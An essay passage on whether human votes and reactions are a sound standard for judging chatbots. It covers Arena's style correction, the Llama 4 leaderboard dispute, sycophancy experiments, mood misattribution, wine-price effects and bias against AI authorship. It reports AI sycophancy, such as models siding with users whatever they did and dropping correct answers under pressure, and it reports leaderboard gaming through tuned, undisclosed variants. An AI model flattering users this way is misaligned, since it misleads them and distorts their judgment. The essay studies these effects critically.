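The best-known public ranking of chatbots is based on votes from whoever visits Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected more than 82 million votes.

The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and chooses the strengths that best fit the results. If models A and B have strengths a and b:

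> probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

A model can gain strength by writing longer or neater answers as well as more accurate ones. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length and for formatting such as headings, lists and bold type. With length alone, the formula becomes:

> probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γz)), where z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

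The number γ measures how much voters favour length, and it is estimated from the votes, as are the strengths. Suppose γ is 1.2, A and B are equally strong, and A writes 400 words to B's 200. Then z is 1/3, γz is 0.4, and A wins about 60% of the votes. The ordinary ranking would put A ahead, but the corrected one would rank them equal because A's lead comes from length.

The correction changed the real ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later LMArena analysis that also covered tone, reported a coefficient of 0.238 for length, while the largest formatting coefficient, for headings, was 0.029. Arena found that voters also liked enthusiasm, choosing "very positive" answers over neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative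 answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some people ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may win because they are better. A student who asks for help with a proof wants to see the steps, and a correction for length could penalise a model for including them. The votes can show that length affects people's reactions, but not whether we should discount that effect.

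Other corrections are easier to defend. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in one kind of comparison voters favoured the answer on the left, though position has no bearing on quality. They also favoured models made by the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both, though the second preference could partly be a reasonable wish for consistency. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that corrects for loading time as well as style. Correcting for loading time makes sense when judging a poem, but less sense when judging a service that people use in a hurry.

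### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but entered a different version in Arena's ranking. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "customized" to optimise for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of its contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the customized version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. AI News reports that when Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked below older models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

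heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". If voters' reactions determine which model is best, tuning a model to please them makes it better. Meta's critics still had a good complaint that doesn't depend on any view about quality. Like the cooks who send a recognised critic a better plate, the company had earned its score with something other customers couldn't get.

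In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) then found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. Some companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. This inflates scores even when the variants are equally good, because some score higher by luck. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will score about 20 points too high on average.

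Singh and colleagues also trained a model on increasing amounts of data from the site. Its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which suggests that companies with more of this data can learn what these particular voters like. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed some of the paper's figures, such as the share of open models on the site, which it put at 40.9% instead of 8.8%.

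### Checking what voters don't check

Style correction adjusts for something voters noticed, but not for mistakes they missed. Arena accepts that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims takes time. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with automated fact-checking. Software extracts the claims in each answer that someone could check online, and AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins on accuracy. By default, accuracy has a weight of 25% in the combined score.

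Checking the claims in an answer adds information that the voter lacked, so in Pettit's terms it addresses a limiting factor. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have about an even chance of containing at least one false claim. Arena found only a weak correlation between a model's popularity and its accuracy. As accuracy was given more weight in the ranking, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady, Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 dropped sharply.

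An answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model could do well on accuracy by saying very little. The votes are meant to prevent this, since people dislike uninformative answers. Arena didn't base the 25% weight on accuracy on a measurement of how much voters care about truth, and users who want medical advice might reasonably want more. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that visitors have to switch on the accuracy correction, so the ranking most people see still depends more on unaided preference.

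### What people say they want

People ask for truthfulness more often than any other value, so one might expect voters to welcome the correction. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed short instructions that 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an imaginary AI system. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them. No other value reached 25%, with friendly helpfulness at 23% and politeness at 22%.

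But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the consensus of experts, with sources. Others wanted every side of a question so they could make up their own minds, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness was suppressing. If three such people asked whether rent control works, an answer that satisfied one might strike another as evasive and the third as censored. A reward model trained on their combined votes would learn which answer won most often, but not that the voters were judging by different standards.

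They also disagreed about how human an AI should seem. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted a human manner and 33% rejected it. Some asked for empathy while knowing it wouldn't be real, and one wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Others called a humanlike AI creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. Many instructions were conditional, such as a request that the AI never sound human unless asked, and a vote between two answers can't express such conditions.

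These percentages are rough. The respondents were English-speaking online workers. They wrote about 40 words each, so someone who didn't mention honesty may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories agreed only moderately.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also looked at 50 conversations from the same project, in which people had chosen between answers from different models. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that people who ask for truth can still choose a less accurate answer. Those users might have chosen differently if someone had pointed out the errors.

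It probably wouldn't have changed the mind of another user, who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the accurate answers as propaganda. To predict what he would choose if well informed, a developer would first have to decide which sources count as informing him. People who ask for truthfulness disagree about that too.

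## Do flattery, mood and intoxication disqualify a reaction?

People who disagree about which sources to trust may still agree about why someone reacted as she did. A user who loved her goldfish poem might remember that she'd had two drinks, or learn that the chatbot compliments everyone's imagination. If she then thinks less of the poem, she has a reason to discount her earlier verdict without anyone having to decide beforehand how good the poem was. But she might still like it just as much, and some feelings that come from outside a poem may help a person read it.

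### Fear in the cinema

A woman watches a horror film with her heart pounding. If the film has frightened her, her fear counts in its favour, because horror films are meant to frighten. But if a lorry nearly hit her on the way to the cinema, the near miss may be the cause, and she could mistakenly credit the film. Psychologists call a feeling integral if it comes from the thing a person is judging, and incidental if it comes from something else.

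In *Mood as Information* (2003), the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore explain how incidental feelings can affect a judgement. People often judge a thing by asking themselves how they feel about it, and they assume their current feelings are relevant unless something makes them doubt it. Moods are more likely to mislead them than emotions, because an angry person usually knows what the anger is about, whereas a bad mood has no obvious object. Anger may therefore affect unrelated judgements most after it has faded into general irritability.

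### Reminding people of the rain

A reaction passes the survival test if it persists once the person learns what caused it. Schwarz and Clore published two experiments of this kind in 1983. In one, students sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, which put them in a matching mood. They then rated how satisfied they were with life in general.

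The experimenters had told some students that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told the rest nothing. When rating their lives, sad students who could blame the room gave their sadness less weight, while those who had been told the room was elating gave it more weight.

In the other experiment, an interviewer phoned students at the University of Illinois, pretending to call from out of town. She called either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or several days into a period of low cloud and rain. Students were more satisfied with their lives on the sunny days, but the rain did not lower their ratings if she had first made them think about it by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?"

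In both experiments the reminder changed only the ratings of people in a bad mood. Schwarz and Clore had expected something like this, because they thought people look for explanations of bad moods more than of good ones. If they are right, the survival test will work poorly for flattery, since few people investigate why they feel pleased.

### Does the weather matter at all?

Later studies have cast doubt on the weather result. Simonsohn's *Rain & Happiness* (2015) points out that the 1983 difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, more than the roughly 1.5-point gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. He describes the effect in 90,000 Australian survey responses as basically zero. A study of a million Americans also found no effect, even on days unusually sunny or cloudy for the season.

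Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), the economists who analysed the Australian data, instead report robust evidence in *Subjective wellbeing* that daily weather affects life satisfaction. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a survey of that size can detect an effect too small to matter. Yarkoni (2015), in *the mysterious inefficacy of weather*, adds that large studies find very little connection between weather and mood.

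Simonsohn also notices that the original result came from the rainy days. Students were unhappier than usual in the rain but no happier than usual in the sun. Another possible reason the reminder made no difference on sunny days, then, is that there was no boost for it to remove.

Schwarz replied to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about people misreading their moods, not about weather, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the theory could still be true. But the weather study only weakly supports the survival test, because reminding people of the rain can remove its influence only if the rain was influencing them. The soundproof room experiment doesn't have this problem, but it is only one experiment.

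Some newer evidence supports the theory. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* tracked people's feelings from moment to moment and found that their satisfaction ratings rose and fell with how they felt at the time. The study was correlational, so it can't show that the feelings caused the ratings.

In *The Affect Misattribution Procedure Revisited*, Pillaud and Ric examined a laboratory task in which people see a pleasant or unpleasant image just before they judge something unrelated. The image usually influences the judgement. In three preregistered experiments, slightly changing the answer options cancelled or even reversed this effect. Pillaud and Ric think that people simplify the task to "is this pleasant, yes or no?" and use the feeling from the image to answer. So the influence of an unrelated feeling depends partly on what question people think they are answering.

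### What it means to pass the test

A diner who knows that hunger improves her dinner still enjoys it. A joke may stop being funny once somebody explains how it works, although nothing was wrong with laughing at it. So people can keep a reaction after learning that something outside the thing itself caused it, and they can lose a reaction for reasons that don't discredit it. The test mainly shows which causes a person considers irrelevant. That matters under the informed-responder standard but not under the actual-user standard.

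Flattery can also work on people who see through it. Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found in 2010 that when an advertiser's compliments had an obvious ulterior motive, people consciously discounted them but kept a favourable gut reaction. That reaction influenced their later behaviour more than their considered opinion did. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings that people rate a flattering computer more highly even when they recognise that its praise is insincere. A user might therefore sincerely say that the chatbot's compliment no longer affects her and still come back to it more often.

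### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people like an AI that sides with them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Some then read an AI reply that defended the writer, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

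In both experiments, people rated the quality of the supportive replies about 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. They also felt more in the right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds an experiment in which the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. With that experiment included, the increase in rated quality ranged from 9 to 15%.

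These figures compare support with disapproval, without a neutral condition, partly because readers tended to take neutral replies as support. So the 9% could reflect higher ratings for flattery, lower ratings for criticism, or both. In the live conversations, the critical model condemned users whatever they had done, so some of those who rated it low may have been right. This objection applies less to the Reddit disputes, where the critical reply at least matched the forum's verdict.

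People who knew that an AI had written the reply were swayed as much as people who thought a person had. But knowing that a reply comes from an AI is different from knowing that it would have taken anyone's side, so this result isn't the survival test. Participants often described the supportive model as "objective" or "fair". Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once sycophancy becomes visible, just as people lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. At the end of the live experiment, they told participants whether their model had been set to agree or disagree. Asking for the ratings again then would have tested the suggestion.

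### More flattery, no more approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement and to change its position only if the user gave it a good reason. They told another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. Each of 200 people used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated that version on five-point scales.

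| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect (points above accuracy-first) | Satisfaction (points above accuracy-first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-first | 82% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 60% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

The accuracy figures come from a separate automated test, in which a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers.

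People found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the ordinary one, and both scored slightly lower on satisfaction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest benefit from flattery.

The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. On one set of opinion questions, its answer matched the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with about half the time if it had ignored that view. The study therefore shows only that adding flattery to an already agreeable assistant didn't measurably improve its ratings, not that flattery has no effect on ratings.

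It doesn't show that people dislike accuracy either. There is no established right answer about the four-day week, and Naveed and Fain didn't vary the assistant's tone separately from its willingness to disagree. People might have been happy with an assistant that disagreed as often but more warmly.

In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. The drafts improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Their final quality, as graded by another AI model, did not differ significantly between versions, although users of the accuracy-first assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the ordinary one. Some participants may have found the emails too easy for good criticism to make much difference.

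Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that flattery can make people trust an AI less and see it as less competent. About 1,000 people read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, each followed by an AI reply at one of five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell as replies became more flattering. Perceived warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in conflicts over personal relationships it rose again at the hyper-sycophantic level.

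This needn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. They compared only support with disapproval, and a curve that rises and then falls can still end higher than it began. The questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. For each reply, Yu and Rau asked people whether the AI was "just telling me what I wanted to hear", along with five similar questions. Like the interviewer's question about the weather, these could have made people notice the flattery and discount it. Researchers could check this by leaving the questions out for half the participants. If trust kept rising with flattery among them, we would know that the flattery worked mainly on people who hadn't thought about it.

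### Rating ideas after cannabis

Intoxication usually passes within hours, so a person can easily compare her reactions with and without it. Heng, Barnes and Yam (2022), in *Cannabis Use Does Not Increase Actual Creativity but Biases Evaluations of Creativity*, compared different people instead. They randomly assigned light cannabis users in an American state where the drug is legal to begin the study either within 15 minutes of using it or at least 12 hours afterwards. The 191 participants had four minutes to think of creative uses for a brick, and then rated their own ideas.

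Cannabis made people more cheerful, which raised their opinion of their own ideas. But two research assistants and 430 online raters, none of whom knew who had used cannabis, did not find those ideas more creative. According to IFLScience's *Sorry Stoners, Cannabis Probably Doesn't Make You As Creative As You Think*, 140 people in a second experiment suggested ways for a local band to make more money and also judged strangers' answers to a different task. The cannabis users were more generous about the strangers' answers too, so the effect wasn't just pride in their own work.

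Heng and colleagues couldn't fully control who was intoxicated, because participants used their own cannabis at home. Among the 117 who returned a usable saliva test, 72% of the cannabis group tested positive, but so did 36% of the control group. The researchers also didn't register their hypotheses in advance. Other evidence on whether cannabis makes people creative is mixed. *High Expectations* (2024), a study of programmers, cites one paper that found cannabis users more creative because they were more open to experience, and another that found impairment at high doses.

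The "actual creativity" in the paper's title also depends on people's reactions, those of raters who didn't know which group an idea came from. The researchers multiplied each idea's novelty rating by its usefulness rating. Scores from the research assistants and the online raters correlated only weakly (0.23), so these judges were not detecting creativity very precisely. Someone who thinks that cannabis helps people appreciate odd ideas could ask why the raters' verdict should be the standard. Not knowing who used cannabis protects the raters from one bias, but it doesn't show that they noticed everything worthwhile in the ideas about a brick.

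### The case for letting feelings count

Schwarz and Clore discuss a case in which a happy feeling counts against a story. If someone asks how well a sad story succeeded in making us sad, and we feel cheerful, we conclude that it failed. Our cheerfulness is still evidence that the story was enjoyable, but the question wasn't about enjoyment. They compare the story to a sweet biscuit, which can taste good and still be a poor salty snack.

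The same goes for kindness in a chatbot's replies. If a man whose dog has just died asks for comfort, the warmth he feels is what he asked for, not a distortion. If he asks whether he should have taken the dog to the vet sooner, the same warmth is no evidence that the answer is correct. A single rating for "quality" combines these two reactions. Yu and Rau's results suggest that a moderate amount of support can even help an AI seem competent, perhaps because people listen more easily to advice from someone who has acknowledged their feelings.

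Du and colleagues distinguish empathy from sycophancy by intention: an empathetic person tries to understand someone, while a sycophantic person tries to please them. This works well for people, but Du and colleagues also say that AI systems have no such intentions, so for a chatbot we have to look at the reply. We can check, for example, whether it mentions specifics of the man's situation and whether it would have been just as approving if he had neglected the dog.

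Music gives another reason not to exclude reactions influenced by feelings. A listener who arrives tense from work may hear a slow movement as a series of delays, but he may be able to follow it after half an hour in a comfortable chair. Brandt's ban on artificially induced relaxation would arguably exclude his relaxed reaction. But tension is also a feeling, and we would be left with the reaction it influenced.

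Every judge is in some mood. Even the "perfect serenity of mind" that Hume wanted in critics is a mood, and it suits some works better than others. It might be wrong for a farce or a protest song. So we can't identify distorted reactions just by asking whether a mood affected them, or by comparing them with the reactions of someone who feels nothing.

### Preparing a judge and replacing the work

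A better approach is to keep the influence the same and change the work. An influence prepares a judge if it makes her reaction depend more on what is in the work. It replaces the work as the cause of her reaction if she would have reacted in much the same way to almost any work.

Suppose a listener rates two recordings of the same piece out of ten. One pianist plays with care, and the other rushes and misses notes. When the listener is tense, he gives them 6 and 4. A drink could change his ratings in several ways:

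| Listener | Careful recording | Careless recording | Effect of the drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, no drink | 6 | 4 | – |
| After a drink | 8 | 4 | prepares him to hear the difference |
| After a drink | 8 | 6 | raises both ratings equally |
| After a drink | 8 | 8 | replaces the recordings |

We only need to check whether the listener still responds to the differences between the recordings, which we can do without already knowing how good either one is. This avoids much of the circularity in defining normal conditions. We still need some idea of which differences matter, since a drink might also make him care intensely about the hiss on the tape.

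Hunger often works like the third row, because it makes most dishes more enjoyable. This doesn't distort a diner's comparison of two dishes at one meal, but it does if she eats one hungry and the other full. Compliments cause the same problem in AI training. If a rater compares a poem that comes with a compliment to one that comes without, the compliment boosts only the first, and the reward model may learn to favour compliments. Developers could check for this by moving the compliment to the other poem. If the rater's preference moves with it, she was responding to the compliment.

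We can't yet say which row describes cannabis. Heng and colleagues show that it raised people's ratings, but we would also need to know how well intoxicated judges distinguished between ideas compared with sober ones. If they still preferred the ideas that other people found creative, they were generous but paying attention, whereas if they liked everything about equally, they had stopped judging. The experiments are public, so someone with access to the ratings of strangers' ideas could try to make this comparison.

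The test is less decisive for comfort. A hug may comfort a grieving man whatever he has done, and it is no worse for that. A reply that would soothe anyone can also succeed as comfort, but it fails as advice, because advice should change with the facts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the participants who felt more certain that they were right had taken the support as a judgement on their conduct, although the live model would have supported them whatever they had done.

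The same comparison helps with the woman who buried her father last month and wept at an elegy. If a rhyme in a sympathy card would have made her weep just as much, her grief caused nearly all of her reaction. If the elegy moved her and the card didn't, her grief may have made her a better reader of the elegy than someone who has never lost anyone.

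## Does a reaction based on a false belief count?

A bereaved reader can weep at an elegy without being wrong about anything. Someone who enjoys a wine because he thinks it cost $90, when it cost $10, is wrong about the price, though his enjoyment may be real. Refusing to count any reaction that depends on a false belief would exclude his enjoyment, but it would also exclude the astonishment of an audience that wrongly thinks a conjuror's coin is still in his left hand.

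### One wine at two prices

In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and three colleagues published an experiment on whether a wine's price changes how it tastes. According to Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception*, 20 volunteers tasted what they thought were five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle, and rated them during a brain scan. There were only three wines. NEJM Clinician's *or, at least, wines by their price tags* explains that one appeared at both $5 and $45, and another at both $10 and $90. The researchers had told the volunteers the study was about tasting time and flavour.

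The volunteers said they liked the same wine more when they thought it cost more. Brain scans also showed more activity at the higher price in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that researchers associate with pleasant experiences. This suggests that the price changed the experience and that the volunteers weren't just giving higher ratings to avoid looking ignorant, although activity in one area can't show exactly what a person feels.

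Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 people in *How context alters value* (2017). The participants sipped identical wines through a tube after seeing different prices on a screen, then tasted the wines blind a week after the scans.

| Price the tasters saw | Average pleasantness rating |
|---|---|
| €3 | 4.19 |
| none | 5.03 |
| €18 | 5.21 |

The low price reduced enjoyment of the wine more than the high price increased it. But if wine is less enjoyable in a scanner than at a table, these figures may understate the effect of the high price.

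It would be odd to call the wine itself better at the higher price, since both samples were the same wine. On a response-dependent view, we could say so only by including the price tag in the conditions for judging wine, and then a shop could improve its wine by writing a higher price on the label. Drinking the wine was better at the higher price, though, because pleasure is part of what makes drinking wine worthwhile. That pleasure seems to have some value even though it rested on a mistake, since the volunteer lost nothing by the mistake. It is more plausible that the pleasure is worthless for a man who spent his savings on a cellar of the wine, but his loss is the money, and the pleasure makes up for a little of it.

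### Changing the author's name

Price isn't part of a wine's taste, but authorship is harder to set aside because who wrote a poem may affect what it means. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment in which 696 people rated ten poems on seven-point scales. Five were by poets such as Shakespeare and Emily Dickinson, and ChatGPT had written the other five in the styles of other poets. The researchers told one group that poets had written all ten, told another that an AI had, and told a third nothing about who wrote them.

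Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the results. In the label experiment, people who thought poets had written the poems rated them 0.81 points higher than people who thought an AI had. Some of that gap may reflect fame, because the human label named a well-known poet. Readers who knew nothing about the authors, however, rated the AI poems higher, at an average of 5.30 against 4.18 for the human ones.

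Porter and Machery think readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied with *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024). If he is right, hiding the authors' names removed prejudice, a perturbing factor, but not the readers' inexperience with difficult poems, a limiting factor.

Larger studies confirm that an AI label lowers ratings, though usually not by much. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports an average drop of 6.2% across 16 experiments with about 27,000 people. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers tried giving the AI a human name, praising its abilities and describing the work as a collaboration with a person, but none of this reliably raised the ratings. The best explanation they found for the lower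 ratings was that the writing seemed less authentic.

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable effect of authorship labels on ratings of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude. The 254 readers rated the stories 4.72 on average when they were labelled as human-written, 4.52 when they were labelled as AI-written and 4.37 when they had no label. This is compatible with the larger studies, because a 6.2% penalty would lower a rating of 4.72 by about 0.29 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

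People also don't always treat a story as worse when they say it is. In an experiment by Martin Abel, 654 people read the start of a story. They rated it lower if it had an AI label, but spent as long reading it and were willing to pay as much to finish it.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, which combines the results of many experiments, found that the effect in visual art was small for perception and emotional response but moderate for judgements of meaning. We would expect roughly this pattern if knowing who made a picture were more relevant to what it means than to how it looks. But prejudice could produce the same pattern, because it can more easily change the meaning people find in a picture than the colours they see.

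In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) asked people which of two passages better matched a given style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Authorship should hardly matter to that question. One passage came from Barbara Wright's translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in 99 ways. The other, shown beside it, was GPT-4's own version, written for 30 of the 99 exercises. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

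| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI models' choices of GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The models were more biased against AI writing than the people were, and they gave reasons. With correct labels, they praised Wright's phonetic spelling of Cockney as authentic, but with the labels swapped, some called it incomprehensible or a caricature. In a second study, Haverals and Martin looked at cases where a model appealed to the rules of a style under both sets of labels. In 30% of them, the model used the rules to support one passage under the correct labels and the other under the swapped ones. Which of two passages follows a rule doesn't depend on who wrote them, though authorship might reasonably affect how moving a passage is.

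### What a blind judge can't know

These results make a good case for hiding the author's name, but hiding it doesn't stop people from guessing. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online test in which 11,123 people sorted 50 pictures into human-made and AI-made and were asked to name a favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the figure was about the same for pictures that were really AI-made. Believing a picture was human-made may have made people like it more, or liking it may have made them believe it was human-made. Either way, the judges had beliefs about who had made the pictures.

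Among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 37% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it. Whether they should now pick a different favourite depends on whether a picture's origin is relevant to its quality. If it is, a blind test withholds information a judge needs.

The best-known test case is a forgery. In 1937 the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren passed off his own *Supper at Emmaus* as a lost Vermeer. The eminent Vermeer scholar Abraham Bredius declared it a masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum bought it. After the war, Dutch authorities arrested van Meegeren for selling another "Vermeer" to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. Van Meegeren confessed that he had painted both, and he painted one more in front of witnesses to prove it. Visitors who had admired the *Supper* had been looking at the same paint, so we might wonder what they had been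 wrong about besides who painted it.

Kendall Walton's 1970 article "Categories of Art" suggests an answer. As Savčić (2025) explains in *Artworks or Aesthetic Objects?*, Walton thinks people see a work as belonging to some category, and that the category affects which features they notice. Flatness is a *standard* feature of paintings, so viewers take it for granted. Colours and shapes are *variable*, so they stand out. An object sticking out of the canvas would be *contra-standard*, because it counts against the work being a painting.

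Walton imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* moulded into hills or jagged ridges. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints, he points out that these people would see Picasso's own picture as a perfectly flat guernica. They would take the figures for granted and notice the flatness. Walton thinks that the picture, which seems violent and dynamic to us, might seem cold or dull to them. His argument goes roughly like this:

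1. The aesthetic qualities a work seems to have depend on the category in which people perceive it.
2. For any given work, some categories are correct and others are not.
3. A work really has the qualities it seems to have when people perceive it in a correct category.
4. Which categories are correct depends partly on the work's history.
5. So people can't establish a work's aesthetic qualities just by examining it, however carefully.

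In *Aesthetic Properties*, a 2020 reply to critics, Walton says that people often perceive works correctly without checking their history, just as they recognise a mountain goat without first ruling out a trick with mirrors. He also says that viewers rarely see a picture *as* forged. But the fact that it is forged can change which category is correct, and therefore which qualities it has. The *Supper* would be a bold departure from Vermeer's famous quiet interiors if he had painted it in the seventeenth century, but as a picture from the 1930s it is a pastiche. Its admirers were therefore wrong about its boldness, but not necessarily about its colours.

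Premise 2 is the most controversial. *An Institutional Theory of Art Categories* (Sen 2022) quotes Walton's four considerations that help to make a category correct: the work has many of the category's standard features, it is better or more rewarding when perceived that way, the artist intended or thought of it that way, and the artist's society recognised the category. Sen objects to relying on intention, because the writer of an incoherent story could rescue it by calling it absurdist. Forgery also makes intention hard to apply, since van Meegeren intended other people to see a Vermeer but himself thought of the picture as an imitation. If only the second consideration counted, it would be correct to serve every wine as a $90 bottle, because people would enjoy it more.

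Sen proposes instead that critics settle on correct categories much as drivers settle on a side of the road, because everyone gains from a shared practice. This explains how readers can rightly treat Kafka as an existentialist, though that category was established only after he wrote. It also makes a work's quality relative to a community, and a community can settle on a mistake. The philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that each van Meegeren forgery that experts accepted as a Vermeer changed their idea of what a Vermeer looked like, which made the next forgery more convincing.

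Savčić argues that some AI pictures have no correct category. AICAN, the system she discusses, works without a human artist and learns to avoid established styles, so its pictures lack both an artist's intention and a recognised genre. She concludes that we can enjoy them as we enjoy a sunset but shouldn't evaluate them as artworks. The argument doesn't extend easily to the goldfish poem, because a user asked for the poem and short comic poems about pets are a familiar genre.

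Judges can sometimes avoid the dilemma by learning an item's category but not its maker. Olive oil tasters don't know who made an oil, but they know it is olive oil, in which bitterness is a merit. A poetry jury could similarly be told a poem's date and form but not its author. Knowing the category would not have helped in 1937, because the date was part of the fraud.

### Three kinds of false belief

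Whether correcting a false belief should change someone's verdict depends on what the belief is about:

| What the belief is about | Example | Should correcting it change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| the thing's own features | A reader thinks a passage never uses the letter e, but it does | Yes, if the verdict relied on that feature |
| its origin or category | A museum visitor thinks a forgery is a Vermeer | Yes for qualities that depend on origin, such as originality, but not for others |
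| something irrelevant | A taster thinks a $10 wine cost $90 | No, because the price should not have affected the verdict in the first place |

The example about the letter e comes from Haverals and Martin. One of Queneau's styles bans the letter, and GPT-4's version used it nine times. When the labels were swapped, AI models chose GPT-4's version in 23 of 36 trials, and one praised it for leaving out the letter. Anyone who liked the passage for that reason was admiring something that wasn't there, like Sobel's woman who wants to marry a man she has misjudged. A reader who liked its jokes has nothing to take back. (Human judges mostly stuck to the rule, and only 6 of 33 chose GPT-4's version under the swapped labels.)

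Beliefs about a work's origin need more care, because they can bear on some of its qualities and not others. A reader who learns that an elegy for a father wasn't about a real death can reasonably find it less sincere, but not less rhythmical. Beliefs about effort are harder to judge. Todasco and Cesare's readers typically guessed that a story took 148 minutes to write if it was labeled human and 6 minutes if it was labeled AI. Those who guessed longer times also enjoyed the stories more. That may be because they admired the effort, or because they assumed that a story they enjoyed must have taken a while. Effort is a reason to admire a writer's achievement, but it doesn't make a plot more exciting.

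Whether an irrelevant belief is true hardly matters. A true $90 price can influence a wine taster as much as a false one, so the remedy is to hide the price rather than correct it. Relevance depends on the question, however, and price is relevant when a British court decides whether goods are satisfactory.

This helps with the reader who found depth in the goldfish poem under a famous poet's name. Her slow reading may have led her to notice things that are in the poem. Once she learns that the famous poet didn't write it, she can keep whatever she can point to in the lines, but she should give up any depth she found only because she assumed that a great poet must have meant something by the bowl.

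### Reactions that the truth would spoil

The survival test suits mistakes about a thing's features, but some good reactions fail it.

A reader who weeps for Anna Karenina knows that Anna never existed, so the reaction doesn't depend on a false belief. The problem arises with a book like *A Million Little Pieces*, which James Frey sold as a memoir of addiction before admitting in 2006 that he had made parts of it up. Readers who were moved because they thought those events had happened lost their reason for being moved, though the sentences were no worse than before.

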